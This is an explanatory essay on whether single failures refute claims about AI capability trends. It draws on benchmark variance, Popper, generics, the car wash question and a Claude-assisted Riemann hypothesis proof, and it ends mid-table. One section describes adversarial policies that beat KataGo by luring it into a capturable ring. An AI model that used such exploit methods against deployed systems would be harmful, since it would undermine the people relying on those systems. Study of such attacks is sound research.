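# Whether single failures can refute claims about AI capability trends

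## The two kinds of evidence in the dispute

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly by most measurements, but people disagree about how informative those measurements are, and they draw on two kinds of evidence. Those who expect fast progress usually point to averages, meaning the share of a large set of tasks that a system gets right, tracked from one model to the next. Those who doubt it often point to a single failure, typically a simple question that a leading system answered foolishly. Averages can rise for years while foolish answers keep turning up, so both sides can keep finding evidence. How much a single failure counts against a rising average, or against a prediction based on it, is a question of both logic and statistics.

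### Language models and prompts

Most of the disputed failures come from language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, a model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. The user's initial text is called the prompt. Developers train the model by adjusting the billions of numbers inside it until its predictions fit a very large body of text. Further training turns the model into an assistant, and newer "reasoning" models also write out intermediate steps before they answer.

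A large language model (LLM) can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes the obvious cause, sampling, in which the software draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities. If "yes" has a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, about three runs in ten will begin with "no", and the rest of the answer will probably defend it.

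Developers can switch this randomness off by setting a number called the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token. The answers still vary a little. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues trace this remaining variation to arithmetic. Computers round their results, so the sum of a long list of numbers depends slightly on the order in which they are added. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size changes that order. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference in the sums can change which one is picked, and the two answers diverge from there.

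Results can vary widely between runs of the same model. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models and 10 reasoning strategies (procedures for getting a model to work through a problem), running each set-up 30 times. On one set of questions, the top strategy outscored its nearest rival in only 77% of paired runs, so a researcher who ran each once would have had a fair chance of ranking them the wrong way round. Scores varied about as much at temperature zero as with sampling switched on. *When Elo Lies* (2026) gives a starker example from programming contests, using the rating scale that chess players use. One model, MiniMax-M2, was rated 1832 on its first run and 1483 on its third because it solved different problems from the same set each time.

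A screenshot of a wrong answer records a single response. It shows that the model can give that answer, but not whether it does so nearly always or once in fifty tries.

### Averages, trends and forecasts

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. In the simplest case, the score is the fraction of tasks answered correctly. With *n* tasks, a single task can change the score by at most 1/*n*, which is ten percentage points on a benchmark of ten tasks and 0.1 percentage points on a benchmark of a thousand.

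Very different models can have the same average. Imagine a model that gets half of the tasks right on every run and the other half wrong on every run, and beside it a model with an even chance at every task. Both score 50%. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates such cases by splitting the variance of a score in two:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \mathrm{Var}_x\big[\mathrm{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \mathrm{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]$$

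Here *A* is the score for one answer, *x* is the task the tester happens to draw, and *ε* is the randomness in the model's answer. The first term after the equals sign is the data variance, which arises because some tasks are harder for the model than others. The last term is the prediction variance, which arises because the model answers the same task differently on different runs. Both imaginary models have a total variance of 0.25. The model with fixed successes and failures has only data variance, so anyone who repeats a question it failed will see it fail again. All of the coin-tossing model's variance is prediction variance, and it gets a failed question right half the time when asked again.

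To find a trend, researchers plot the scores of successive models against their release dates and fit a line to the points. The following invented table covers three models, released a year apart, and ten tasks.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (year 1) | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 40% |
| B (year 2) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 60% |
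| C (year 3) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 80% |

The average doubles in two years. Task 7 fails every time, so a person who had watched only that task would have seen no progress. Performance on task 4 got worse, since A and B could do it and C cannot. This happens with real models too. These failures don't conflict with the right-hand column, because the scores already count them.

A forecast extends the line past the last point. The line in the table rises by two tasks a year, which gives a forecast of 100% in year 4. That forecast depends on task 7, since no model can reach 100% without solving it. A forecast of 90% could still come true if no model ever solved task 7. A score cannot reach 120% in year 5, so a trend in percentages has to flatten near the top however the technology develops.

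Real forecasts have the same two parts, one measured and one assumed. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* relays an example from early 2026, in which the length of certain software engineering tasks that AI systems could carry out was doubling every seven months. At that rate, the systems would manage tasks of several hours by 2027. Under such a trend, the length grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/7) in *t* months, so one hour becomes sixteen hours after 28 months. The doubling up to early 2026 was measured, but the data alone cannot establish that it will continue, so that part of the forecast is an assumption.

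That article is based on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts. According to the report, progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or level off (for lack of data or energy, for example), continue at recent rates, or speed up dramatically if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research. It also warns of an "evaluation gap", in which scores in tests before release often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. This gives doubters grounds for looking beyond average scores, but it leaves open whether single failures are good evidence.

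### Failure counterexamples and their two uses

A failure counterexample is a specific task that an AI system got wrong and that someone cites as evidence against a claim about what AI can do. People use these examples in two different ways.

One use of a reported failure is to warn about a product that people are using today. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich drew such a warning from a trivial question. The models that answered it correctly only some of the time looked the most dangerous for a business, because they can pass the checks before launch and then fail unpredictably. (Wunderlich was writing for Opper, a company that sells businesses access to models and tools for making them more reliable, but the point holds regardless.) Even one failure can be excellent evidence for this purpose. If a hospital needs a system never to invent a dosage, one invented dosage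 shows that the system doesn't meet that requirement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* argues more generally that present techniques can lower failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. Accepting all of this is compatible with expecting rapid progress.

The other use, and the only one discussed from here on, is to argue that the trend is illusory or will stop. In a well-known example from January 2020, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, tried a set of easy prompts on GPT-2, then a recent OpenAI model. When the prompt said that somebody had put two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 continued the sentence with a total of five. Marcus concluded from failures like this that the approach had not worked despite being given every advantage, and that it was time to consider investing in others.

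Two years later Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, took nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed and ran them on an advanced version of its successor, GPT-3. He also tried similar prompts, in case OpenAI had patched the published ones by hand. The newer model got five to seven of the nine right, depending on how strictly one marks, including a question about the number of trophies, which it correctly answered with three.

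The failures in that exchange did not show that the approach had reached its limit, since a model of the same general type overcame most of them. But Alexander added that this did not prove Marcus wrong about the larger question. Someone could fix every fault that a critic listed in ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and the critic could still rightly say that the fixed program had nothing like human intelligence. Marcus's examples were poor evidence for his conclusion, but the conclusion could still be true.

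Calling a trend illusory is also different from saying it will stop, although writers often conflate the two. An illusory trend is one in which scores rose but the ability people care about did not improve, perhaps because models got better at the kind of question that benchmarks contain. People who say a trend will stop accept that the improvement was real, but think the method lacks some ingredient and that the failure is a symptom of this. Researchers can test whether a trend is illusory by looking at performance outside the benchmark. To find out whether it will stop, they have to wait for later results, which they can also bet on, as Alexander and a reader did in 2022 over an image generator's mistakes.

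### The question in 2026

Better models have not settled the dispute. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that most of the language models researchers tested in 2026 advised a user to walk to a nearby car wash to get a car washed. In November of the same year, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. These results do not show one model doing both, and Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, answered the car wash question correctly in every one of Wunderlich's runs. Each result is also a single example, one of success and one of failure, and neither measures average performance.

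People who knew the field well drew opposite lessons from the proof. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalled being asked at a dinner the night before whether such a proof was still several years off, and took the news as a reason to be unsure how long anything else would remain beyond AI. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubted that it would carry over to much else, because software can check every step in mathematics and because of the amount of human guidance involved. Marcus also said that current AI is not trustworthy enough for many applications, the kind of complaint that people usually illustrate with single failures.

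Suppose the average scores of a series of models on a specified set of tasks have been rising, and someone forecasts that the rise will continue. A recent model then fails one task. How much less likely, if at all, does that failure make it that the rise is real, or that it will continue?

Whether a single failure refutes a claim depends partly on the claim. In the invented table, model C's failure on task 7 refutes "model C can do all ten tasks" but not "the average doubled between A and C", because the average already includes that failure. It also matters how the failure was found. A tester who picks one of the ten tasks at random has a one-in-five chance of finding a failure by model C, whereas a critic who searches all ten is certain to find one, as with any model that scores below 100%. People may take the failure to show only that C got task 7 wrong on that run, that C cannot do task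 7, or that C lacks something many other tasks also need. The wrong answer alone establishes only that C failed on that run. To show that C cannot do the task, a critic would have to run it again, and under other conditions. Showing that C lacks something other tasks need would also require evidence from those tasks, because task 7 may be hard for reasons that do not affect them.

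## Which claims a single case can refute

People argue over at least six kinds of claim about AI, and a single case refutes only two of them outright. The table gives an invented example of each.

| Kind of claim | Example | Does one contrary case refute it? | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | "This model never makes a mistake in arithmetic" | Yes | One confirmed mistake |
| Negative | "No language model can prove a new theorem" | Yes | One confirmed proof |
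| Generic | "Language models can reason" | No | Widespread failure, with no agreed threshold |
| Statistical | "This model got at least 90% of these 1,000 questions right" | No | 101 wrong answers |
| Trend | "Top scores on these questions rose by about 20 points a year from 2023 to 2026" | No | Corrected scores, or overlooked models, that don't fit the rise |
| Forecast | "Some model will score 95% by the end of 2027" | No | The date passing without such a score |

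Negative claims are universal claims, since "no language model can prove a new theorem" means every language model lacks the ability. They have their own row because the case that refutes them is a success.

A small change in wording can determine whether a single failure refutes a claim. "This model can answer every question in the set" sounds much like "this model never gets a question in the set wrong". But if the model answers one question wrongly on its first run and correctly on the next forty-nine, the wrong answer refutes only the second claim.

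Forecasts can also contain universal claims. If someone predicts that by the end of 2030 AI will do every task that an office worker does, a single task that no system can do on that date refutes the prediction, but a failure in 2026 doesn't. Most numerical forecasts are much weaker. The time horizon, for example, is the length of task at which a system succeeds half the time, so anyone who forecasts longer time horizons expects many failures.

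### Popper on refutation and probability

The philosopher Karl Popper made the logic of refutation famous in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, published in German in 1934 and in English in 1959. Popper's central point was an asymmetry. No number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but one black swan proves that they aren't. If *S*(*x*) means that a system succeeds at task *x*, then

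$$\neg\,\forall x\, S(x) \iff \exists x\, \neg S(x)$$

The claim "the system succeeds at every task" is false exactly when the system fails at some task, so a single failure refutes it. Successes could prove the claim only if they covered every task, which is impossible for arithmetic because there are infinitely many problems.

The same asymmetry applies to doubters' negative claims. A critic who has watched a hundred models fail at a task may have good reason to expect the next one to fail too, but has not proved that no model can do it.

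Popper added that a stray report does not refute a claim unless other people can reproduce the effect. This matters for AI because an apparent failure may come from a mistake in the answer key or a prompt missing its last line. Since a language model's answers vary from run to run, reproducing a genuine failure means repeating the prompt many times and finding that the wrong answer recurs at some rate.

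Popper had more trouble with probability statements. Suppose someone claims that a model has a 90% chance of correctly answering a question drawn at random from a large pool. Twenty wrong answers in a row would then have a probability of 0.1²⁰. That is tiny but not zero, so twenty failures do not strictly contradict the claim, and neither would two hundred. Popper accepted that no finite set of observations strictly contradicts a probability statement. This was a problem because he wanted scientific theories to be refutable, and physics is full of probability statements. He therefore proposed a methodological rule under which scientists treat a reproducible result that a hypothesis makes extremely improbable as if the hypothesis had ruled it out.

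(The statistical claim in the table avoids this problem because it only reports a count. It turns into a probability claim once someone uses the score to say how the model would do on other questions, or on the same questions tomorrow.)

Testers can make Popper's rule precise by choosing a threshold before they see any results. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tester draws *n* questions at random, the probability of at least *k* wrong answers is

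$$P(K \ge k) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, p^{\,j} (1-p)^{n-j}$$

A tester could ask 100 questions and reject the 90% claim if the model gets 16 or more wrong. This rule would wrongly reject the claim about 4% of the time if the model's true failure rate were 10%, and correctly reject it about 87% of the time if the rate were 20%. These percentages hold only if the tester fixes the number of questions and the threshold in advance. Someone who keeps asking questions until the failures happen to bunch together, and then stops, will reject true claims much more often than 4% of the time.

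Under this rule, the first fifteen wrong answers are compatible with the claim. But a single failure can be strong evidence against a claim of very high reliability. If a model is right 99.99% of the time, as its company claims, the chance of at least one failure in 100 random questions is about 1%, so a tester could reasonably reject the claim at the first wrong answer. This works only if the questions are random, not ones a critic found by searching for failures.

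### Why people keep arguing about whether AI can reason

Philosophers and linguists call sentences like "Language models can reason" generics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations*, a generic carries no information about how many members of a kind have the property. For example, "ravens are black" doesn't answer the question of how many ravens are black, whereas "most of them" does.

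Generics also differ in how many exceptions they allow. "Dogs are mammals" seems to require that every dog is a mammal, while "ravens are black" is true despite a few albinos. "Ducks lay eggs" is true even though only mature females lay them, so most ducks may well be exceptions. Leslie's *Generics* gives a more extreme example, "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", which people accept although very few mosquitoes carry it.

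A listener can't tell from the grammar which of these patterns a new sentence follows, and this is a large part of why the argument about reasoning stalls. Someone who says that models can reason usually means a tendency with exceptions, as in "ravens are black". The doubter hears a claim with no exceptions, as in "dogs are mammals", and offers a counterexample, such as a model that tells someone to walk to the car wash. The first person never denied that there were exceptions, so the counterexample doesn't impress them, and the doubter takes this for evasion.

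The doubter's reading has some merit. We expect someone who understands addition to add any two small numbers correctly. If they told us that 7 and 5 make 13 and couldn't see the mistake, we would wonder what they had understood. If reasoning is like addition in this way, a strange failure does count against the claim that a system can reason. But people fall for trick questions even though they can reason.

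The word "can" adds to the difficulty because it has two senses. In one sense, someone who has juggled five balls once can juggle five balls, and a single success is enough to show that a model can reason. In the other, "can" means being able to do something more or less whenever asked.

"Language models can't reason" is usually a generic too, so single successes don't refute it, just as single failures don't refute its opposite. Some of the properties in question also have no agreed test. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) gives the example of AI art that has won prizes. If someone grants that the art is technically impressive but feels that it lacks real creativity, it is hard to know what evidence would change their mind.

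Generics still have value. Schiller, in *Genericity and Inductive Inference*, argues that seeing many members of a kind with some property gives us evidence for the generic claim rather than the universal one. On this view, someone who has watched models solve a wide range of problems may be justified in believing that models can reason, but not that they reason correctly every time. Schiller adds that inferring a generic from instances is typically, but not always, correct. *Generic Generalizations in Science* argues that an important class of scientific generalizations, which philosophers had interpreted as laws that hold "other things being equal", consists of generics.

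But a generic claim such as "models can reason" is hard to test. People who disagree can find out who is right if the claim is more specific, such as "This model solves at least 80% of the puzzles in this set, with five attempts at each and every attempt counted".

### The attacks on KataGo

Go is a hard case for this way of sorting claims, because an AI system that played far better than any human had a weakness that a human could exploit. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure then looks ahead from the promising moves. More search makes the program stronger.

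Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves, using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Its training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

Their first attacker tricked KataGo, running without search, into ending the game too early. A simple fix stopped this, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games. So the team trained another attacker against the repaired version. This one lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

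The second attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at that setting. With ten million steps per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

Yet the attacker is bad at Go, and human amateurs beat it. It wins by exploiting a particular blind spot, and people can learn to do the same. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the game records and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

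These results refute "KataGo plays better than humans in every position" and "no human can beat KataGo". Both are universal claims, and the refutation is solid because other players have reproduced it. The results do not refute the statistical claim that KataGo beats strong human players in ordinary games. If KataGo were weak in general, the amateurs who beat the attacker should be able to beat KataGo by playing normally, and they can't. Wang and colleagues still call the program "superhuman" in their title, which makes sense only if the word describes its usual level of play.

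KataGo's average win rate depends on which games are counted. If one opponent in a thousand uses the attack and wins 97% of the time, KataGo's overall win rate falls by about a tenth of a percentage point. If every opponent learns the attack, the win rate collapses, although KataGo itself hasn't changed. So "KataGo usually beats strong players" remains true only for opponents who don't know the attack. A statistical claim has to specify the set of cases it covers, because the average can be badly misleading when applied to a different set.

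KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the training games from ring positions. The old attacker then stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of 400 games against the updated program. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. For one, they alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. For the other, they trained a new Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each defence. The win rates below are for ring attacks against programs using 65,536 search steps per move.

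| Defence | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A different kind of neural network | 78% |

The claim that these programs never blunder in ways a human would avoid was still false after every repair, but the defences did help. The program that had been through nine rounds could beat all eight earlier attackers, and attacks on the defended programs generally needed more computing power. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power.

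Whether a single case can refute a trend claim depends on which quantity is supposed to be rising. In 2022, KataGo was already far beyond human level at Go and still made strange blunders. This was a serious problem for the claim that greater average strength would get rid of such blunders, but it didn't contradict the claim that Go programs were getting stronger on average.

### Definitions of general intelligence

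Some claims about AI are universal because of how people define their terms. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles for testing AI, said in December 2024 that artificial general intelligence will be here when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By this standard, calling a system generally intelligent means claiming that no such task exists. One counterexample would refute that claim, even if the system had proved many theorems.

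Failure counterexamples are strongest here, and doubters are right to use them. A system that consistently fails at something almost anyone can do doesn't meet the definition. But if it gets the question right on most runs, or after a trivial rewording, the task isn't really hard for it.

A workable standard would require a system to be at least as reliable as an ordinary person on every task that people find easy. Requiring it never to make a mistake would be too strict, since people also make mistakes on easy tasks. The claim that a system meets the workable standard is statistical about each task and universal across tasks, so one wrong answer doesn't refute it, but one easy task on which the system clearly fails more often than people do is enough to refute it.

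A universal definition also makes general intelligence very hard to establish. Nobody can check every easy task, so the best evidence is that many people have looked hard for a counterexample and failed to find one. A failure that shows a system lacks general intelligence may also be weak evidence about the trend. A system could fall short of Chollet's criterion every year for a decade while the number of tasks it fails drops from thousands to three.

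### One success against "cannot"

Doubters have also made universal claims. Holloway (2024), a fellow at the Walter Bradley Center for Natural & Artificial Intelligence, wrote that a mathematician's "true job of discovering novel theorems is safe forever more", a claim that allows no exceptions. The idea of a permanent barrier was not unusual. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, quotes Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, recalling that only a year earlier people thought a fundamental obstruction might keep language models from ever going beyond their training data.

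If Holloway meant that AI would never discover new theorems, the claim was false by April 2026. That month, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reported that AI systems had in some cases formulated a conjecture, proved it and verified the proof with minimal human intervention. None of these results was a world-beating breakthrough, but any new theorem discovered by AI is enough to refute the claim.

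The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 refuted a more cautious negative claim, that AI could find new results but could not solve a problem that had defeated the best mathematicians for generations. It also answered the reasonable suspicion that AI had been solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, as saying that the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign.

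A counterexample has to be genuine, and mathematicians checked this one with unusual care. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step. Aaronson noted the same day that past bugs in Lean had allowed proofs that 0 = 1, but he bet that this proof would stand. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proved was the Riemann hypothesis rather than an easier statement that looked similar. Several checking programs had accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false one. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records another successful check of all 175,187 files,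 and of a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines that followed on 25 November.

How much the proof refutes still depends on the exact wording of the negative claim. "No language model can prove a famous conjecture without a human expert's help" survives, because Alpöge's announcement, which Mowshowitz reprints, describes steering Claude to the right starting point before Claude pulled ahead. *Position: LLMs Can't Jump* also survives, at least on its face. It argues that language models are "structurally incapable" of the leap by which Einstein arrived at the premises of general relativity, but it grants that a model could plausibly prove theorems once it has the premises. The Riemann hypothesis had already been stated and needed a proof, so this case falls within the exception. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* says only that true novelty is "still largely beyond their reach", and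 the word "largely" allows for one success.

One success shows that something happened at least once, but not how often it would happen again, so it cannot establish a trend any more than one failure can refute one. Estimating the success rate requires knowing about the failed attempts. *The Refutability Gap* (2026) criticizes research on AI reasoning because it tends to omit these, along with the transcripts that would show how much the humans contributed.

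At least one failed AI attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis is public. The hypothesis is that all the inputs at which the zeta function equals zero, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. Scientific American's *No, AI Didn't Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math* describes how an earlier team at Anthropic asked Claude to attempt a proof. Claude quickly gave up, but it later raised the share of these inputs that mathematicians could prove to be on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. The failed attempt did not prove that AI could not solve the problem. It should still be counted among the attempts, though, and nobody outside the company knows how many others there were.

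The smaller results that Quanta Magazine describes are better evidence of a trend than the Riemann proof because there are many of them, but they are a list of successes rather than scores on a fixed set of problems. Marcus's doubt that the Riemann result will carry over to other fields is also about a broader pattern, so the proof alone can't settle it.

The proof was also awkward for forecasters, though Popper's difficulty with probability applies to their forecasts too. Mowshowitz reports that just before the announcement, the forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines people's predictions, was for a solution around 2035. Claude itself, asked about a forty-day window, had given a probability of 0.05%. The proof did not strictly contradict either forecast, because a central estimate of 2035 allows for earlier dates, and events with a probability of 0.05% should happen about once in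 2,000 such forecasts. It would still be sensible to conclude that 0.05% was a bad estimate, particularly as Claude had called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". But people circulated that forecast because it had missed so badly, and a fair assessment of Claude as a forecaster would include the forecasts that nobody posted.

Some people then seem to have concluded too much from the proof. Within about a week, a prediction market's odds that someone would settle another great problem, P versus NP, before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. (P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.) Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction, but he also thought 5% had been too low.

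### Universal claims in public, statistical ones under challenge

A critic could object that sorting claims this way lets AI enthusiasts off too easily. On this view, enthusiasts tell the public that AI can do anything, then say they only meant an average when somebody produces a ridiculous failure. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this kind of manoeuvre after the motte-and-bailey castle, whose defenders use the open courtyard in peacetime and retreat to the tower when attacked. If the public claim is universal, the critic could say, a screenshot of one failure should refute it.

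A single case can refute an absolute claim. If someone says that a model never makes things up, and it makes something up, the claim was false and they should admit it. Doubters who collect failures are doing something useful when someone actually made the claim they target in absolute terms.

The form of a claim is often unclear. In his comment on the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky predicted that the methods behind it should generalize to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". Taken literally, "anything" makes this a universal claim, which one testable task at which AI stays poor would refute. But "should" can also express an expectation that allows exceptions. A fair critic would ask which he meant before offering a counterexample.

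When an enthusiast retreats from a slogan to a statistical claim, the statistical claim may still be true. Whether average scores rose between 2023 and 2026 depends on the scores, not on whether the people who cite them have been candid. A critic who refutes the slogan has not shown that the trend is an illusion.

An enthusiast who replaces a universal claim with a statistical one has to give up any plans that depended on there being no exceptions, and critics could point this out more often than they do. A company can let a model send out invoices unchecked if it never errs, but if it is right 98% of the time, about one invoice in fifty will be wrong, and somebody has to find it.

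Doubters can make the same retreat in the other direction, from "AI cannot do mathematics" to "AI cannot do truly original mathematics" once a model produces a proof. *Position: LLMs Can't Jump* is more careful, because it says in advance that a model might well manage to prove theorems.

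## From one wrong answer to a failure rate

A failure that doesn't refute a claim can still make it less likely. How much less depends on how probable the failure would be if the claim were true, compared with if it were false. This is easy to calculate when a tester draws the question at random.

### What one random failure is worth

Suppose a model can correctly answer either 95% of a large pool of questions (hypothesis A) or 60% of them (hypothesis B). A tester draws one question at random, and the model gets it wrong. The chance of this was 0.05 under A and 0.40 under B. The ratio of these two numbers, called the likelihood ratio, measures how much more probable the failure is under B than under A. Here it is 0.40/0.05, so the failure favours B by 8 to 1.

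The tester also needs to know how plausible the hypotheses were to begin with. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after an observation equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. If A started as the favourite at 9 to 1, then

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{failure})}{P(B \mid \text{failure})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{failure} \mid A)}{P(\text{failure} \mid B)} = 9 \times \frac{0.05}{0.40} \approx 1.1$$

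After one random failure, someone who was 90% sure of A should be about 53% sure. So it is a mistake to always dismiss a single failure as an anecdote.

Successes are evidence too, though each one is weaker evidence than a failure. A right answer favours A by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6 to 1, so it takes five to outweigh one failure. But if A is true, successes are also far more common than failures. If the model fails exactly one of twenty randomly drawn questions, which is the failure rate A predicts, the evidence favours A by about 770 to 1. Reporting only the failure would make this strong evidence for A look like moderate evidence for B.

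The 8 to 1 ratio also depends on A and B being far apart. Between 95% and 90%, one failure favours the lower figure by only 2 to 1. Claims about trends usually involve modest gaps like this. In the invented table of ten tasks, the second model scored 60% and the trend pointed to 80% for the third. One random failure by the third model favours "no better than last year" over "as good as forecast" by 0.40/0.20, or 2 to 1 again. That is some evidence of a stall, but a few more questions could easily reverse it.

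Likelihood ratios multiply only when the observations are independent. Ten failures on ten random questions would favour B by 8¹⁰, more than a billion to one. Ten failures on the same question would not, because the model may get that question wrong every time, in which case the last nine failures add no information about the rest of the pool. The repeated failures do help the tester estimate the failure rate on that one question, which people often confuse with the failure rate across many questions.

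People often find the failures in viral screenshots by looking for them, so such a screenshot is rarely a random draw, and the 8 to 1 figure does not apply to it. But researchers can treat the screenshot as a lead and measure how often the failure happens. In 2026, researchers did this unusually thoroughly for one question.

### The car wash question

In February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and added: "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) recounts that Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. According to IBM, most people on social media either took this as proof that AI isn't very intelligent or blamed the question for leaving out information. One reply from each of four products is little evidence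 for either conclusion.

Wunderlich asked 53 models the question within days. Each had to choose "walk" or "drive" and write down its reasoning, with no other instructions. Only 11 chose to drive. Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. Five models were right every time, 15 were right some of the time, and 33 were never right. For four models, the results of the ten runs differed greatly from the first answer.

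| Model | First run | Ten further runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | Right | 0 right |
| Sonar Pro | Right | 4 right |
| Kimi K2.5 | Right | 5 right |
| GLM-4.7 | Wrong | 6 right |

Sonar's first answer was correctly to drive, but on the bizarre grounds that producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In all ten further runs, the answer gave much the same argument but concluded that the user should walk.

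The average hardly changed with repetition, although Wunderlich says that the results "got worse". On the first run, 11 of 53 answers were right, or 21%. Over the further runs, 106 of 530 were right, or 20%. One run per model was enough to estimate how well these models did as a group, but not to tell which of them could answer the question.

A wrong first answer also predicted a model's later answers better than a right one did. Of the 42 models that were wrong at first, 32 were wrong in all ten further runs, while only five of the 11 that were right at first stayed right in all ten. We should expect this when most models nearly always fail a question. It also supports the people who posted screenshots, because a screenshot of a wrong answer to this question usually did show how the model normally answered.

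"Always" and "never" in these results refer only to ten runs, which is still not many. A model that is right 80% of the time will get all ten right in about one test in nine, and a model that is right 10% of the time will get all ten wrong in about one test in three.

### How people answered

A failure on an easy question seems damning partly because we assume that anyone would get it right. To check, Wunderlich had the survey company Rapidata ask 10,000 people the same question with the same two options. Only 71.5% chose to drive, far fewer than Wunderlich had expected. Seven of the 53 models did better than that, and GPT-5 did about as well, with seven right out of ten.

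This comparison weakens the claim that a wrong answer is a mistake no human would make, but the 33 models that were never right still did far worse than people.

The two percentages also measure different things. The figure for people is the share of 10,000 individuals who answered correctly once, whereas GPT-5's is the share of one model's answers that were correct. Perhaps seven people in ten would choose "drive" every time and the rest would choose "walk" every time, while GPT-5 gave both answers. Some people probably clicked without reading, but random clicks are right half the time, so 57% of people would have had to click at random for carelessness alone to explain the result.

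People do better when they are paying attention. Li and colleagues had trained raters judge 100 everyday dilemmas in which, as with the car wash, an unstated requirement rules out the tempting option. The raters chose the intended option 96.5% of the time. This somewhat overstates their accuracy, because the team used the same ratings to decide which dilemmas to keep. Still, a human baseline can evidently be 70% or 95% depending on who answers, how carefully they answer, and which questions they are given.

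### What changes the answer

Ten runs under one set of conditions give a failure rate for those conditions. Jo showed how much the conditions matter by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same question with different instructions before it. The distance was now 100 metres, and Jo ran each of the six versions 20 times.

The most effective single addition was STAR, a framework people use to prepare for job interviews. It told the model to write down the situation, task, action and result, in that order. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), a follow-up two weeks later, tested the same framework on the next model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both alone and inside the much longer instructions of a commercial interview-coaching product.

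| Instructions before the question | Model | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 20 |
| A role ("expert advisor") | Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 20 |
| Role, plus facts about the user and where the car is parked | Sonnet 4.5 | 6 of 20 |
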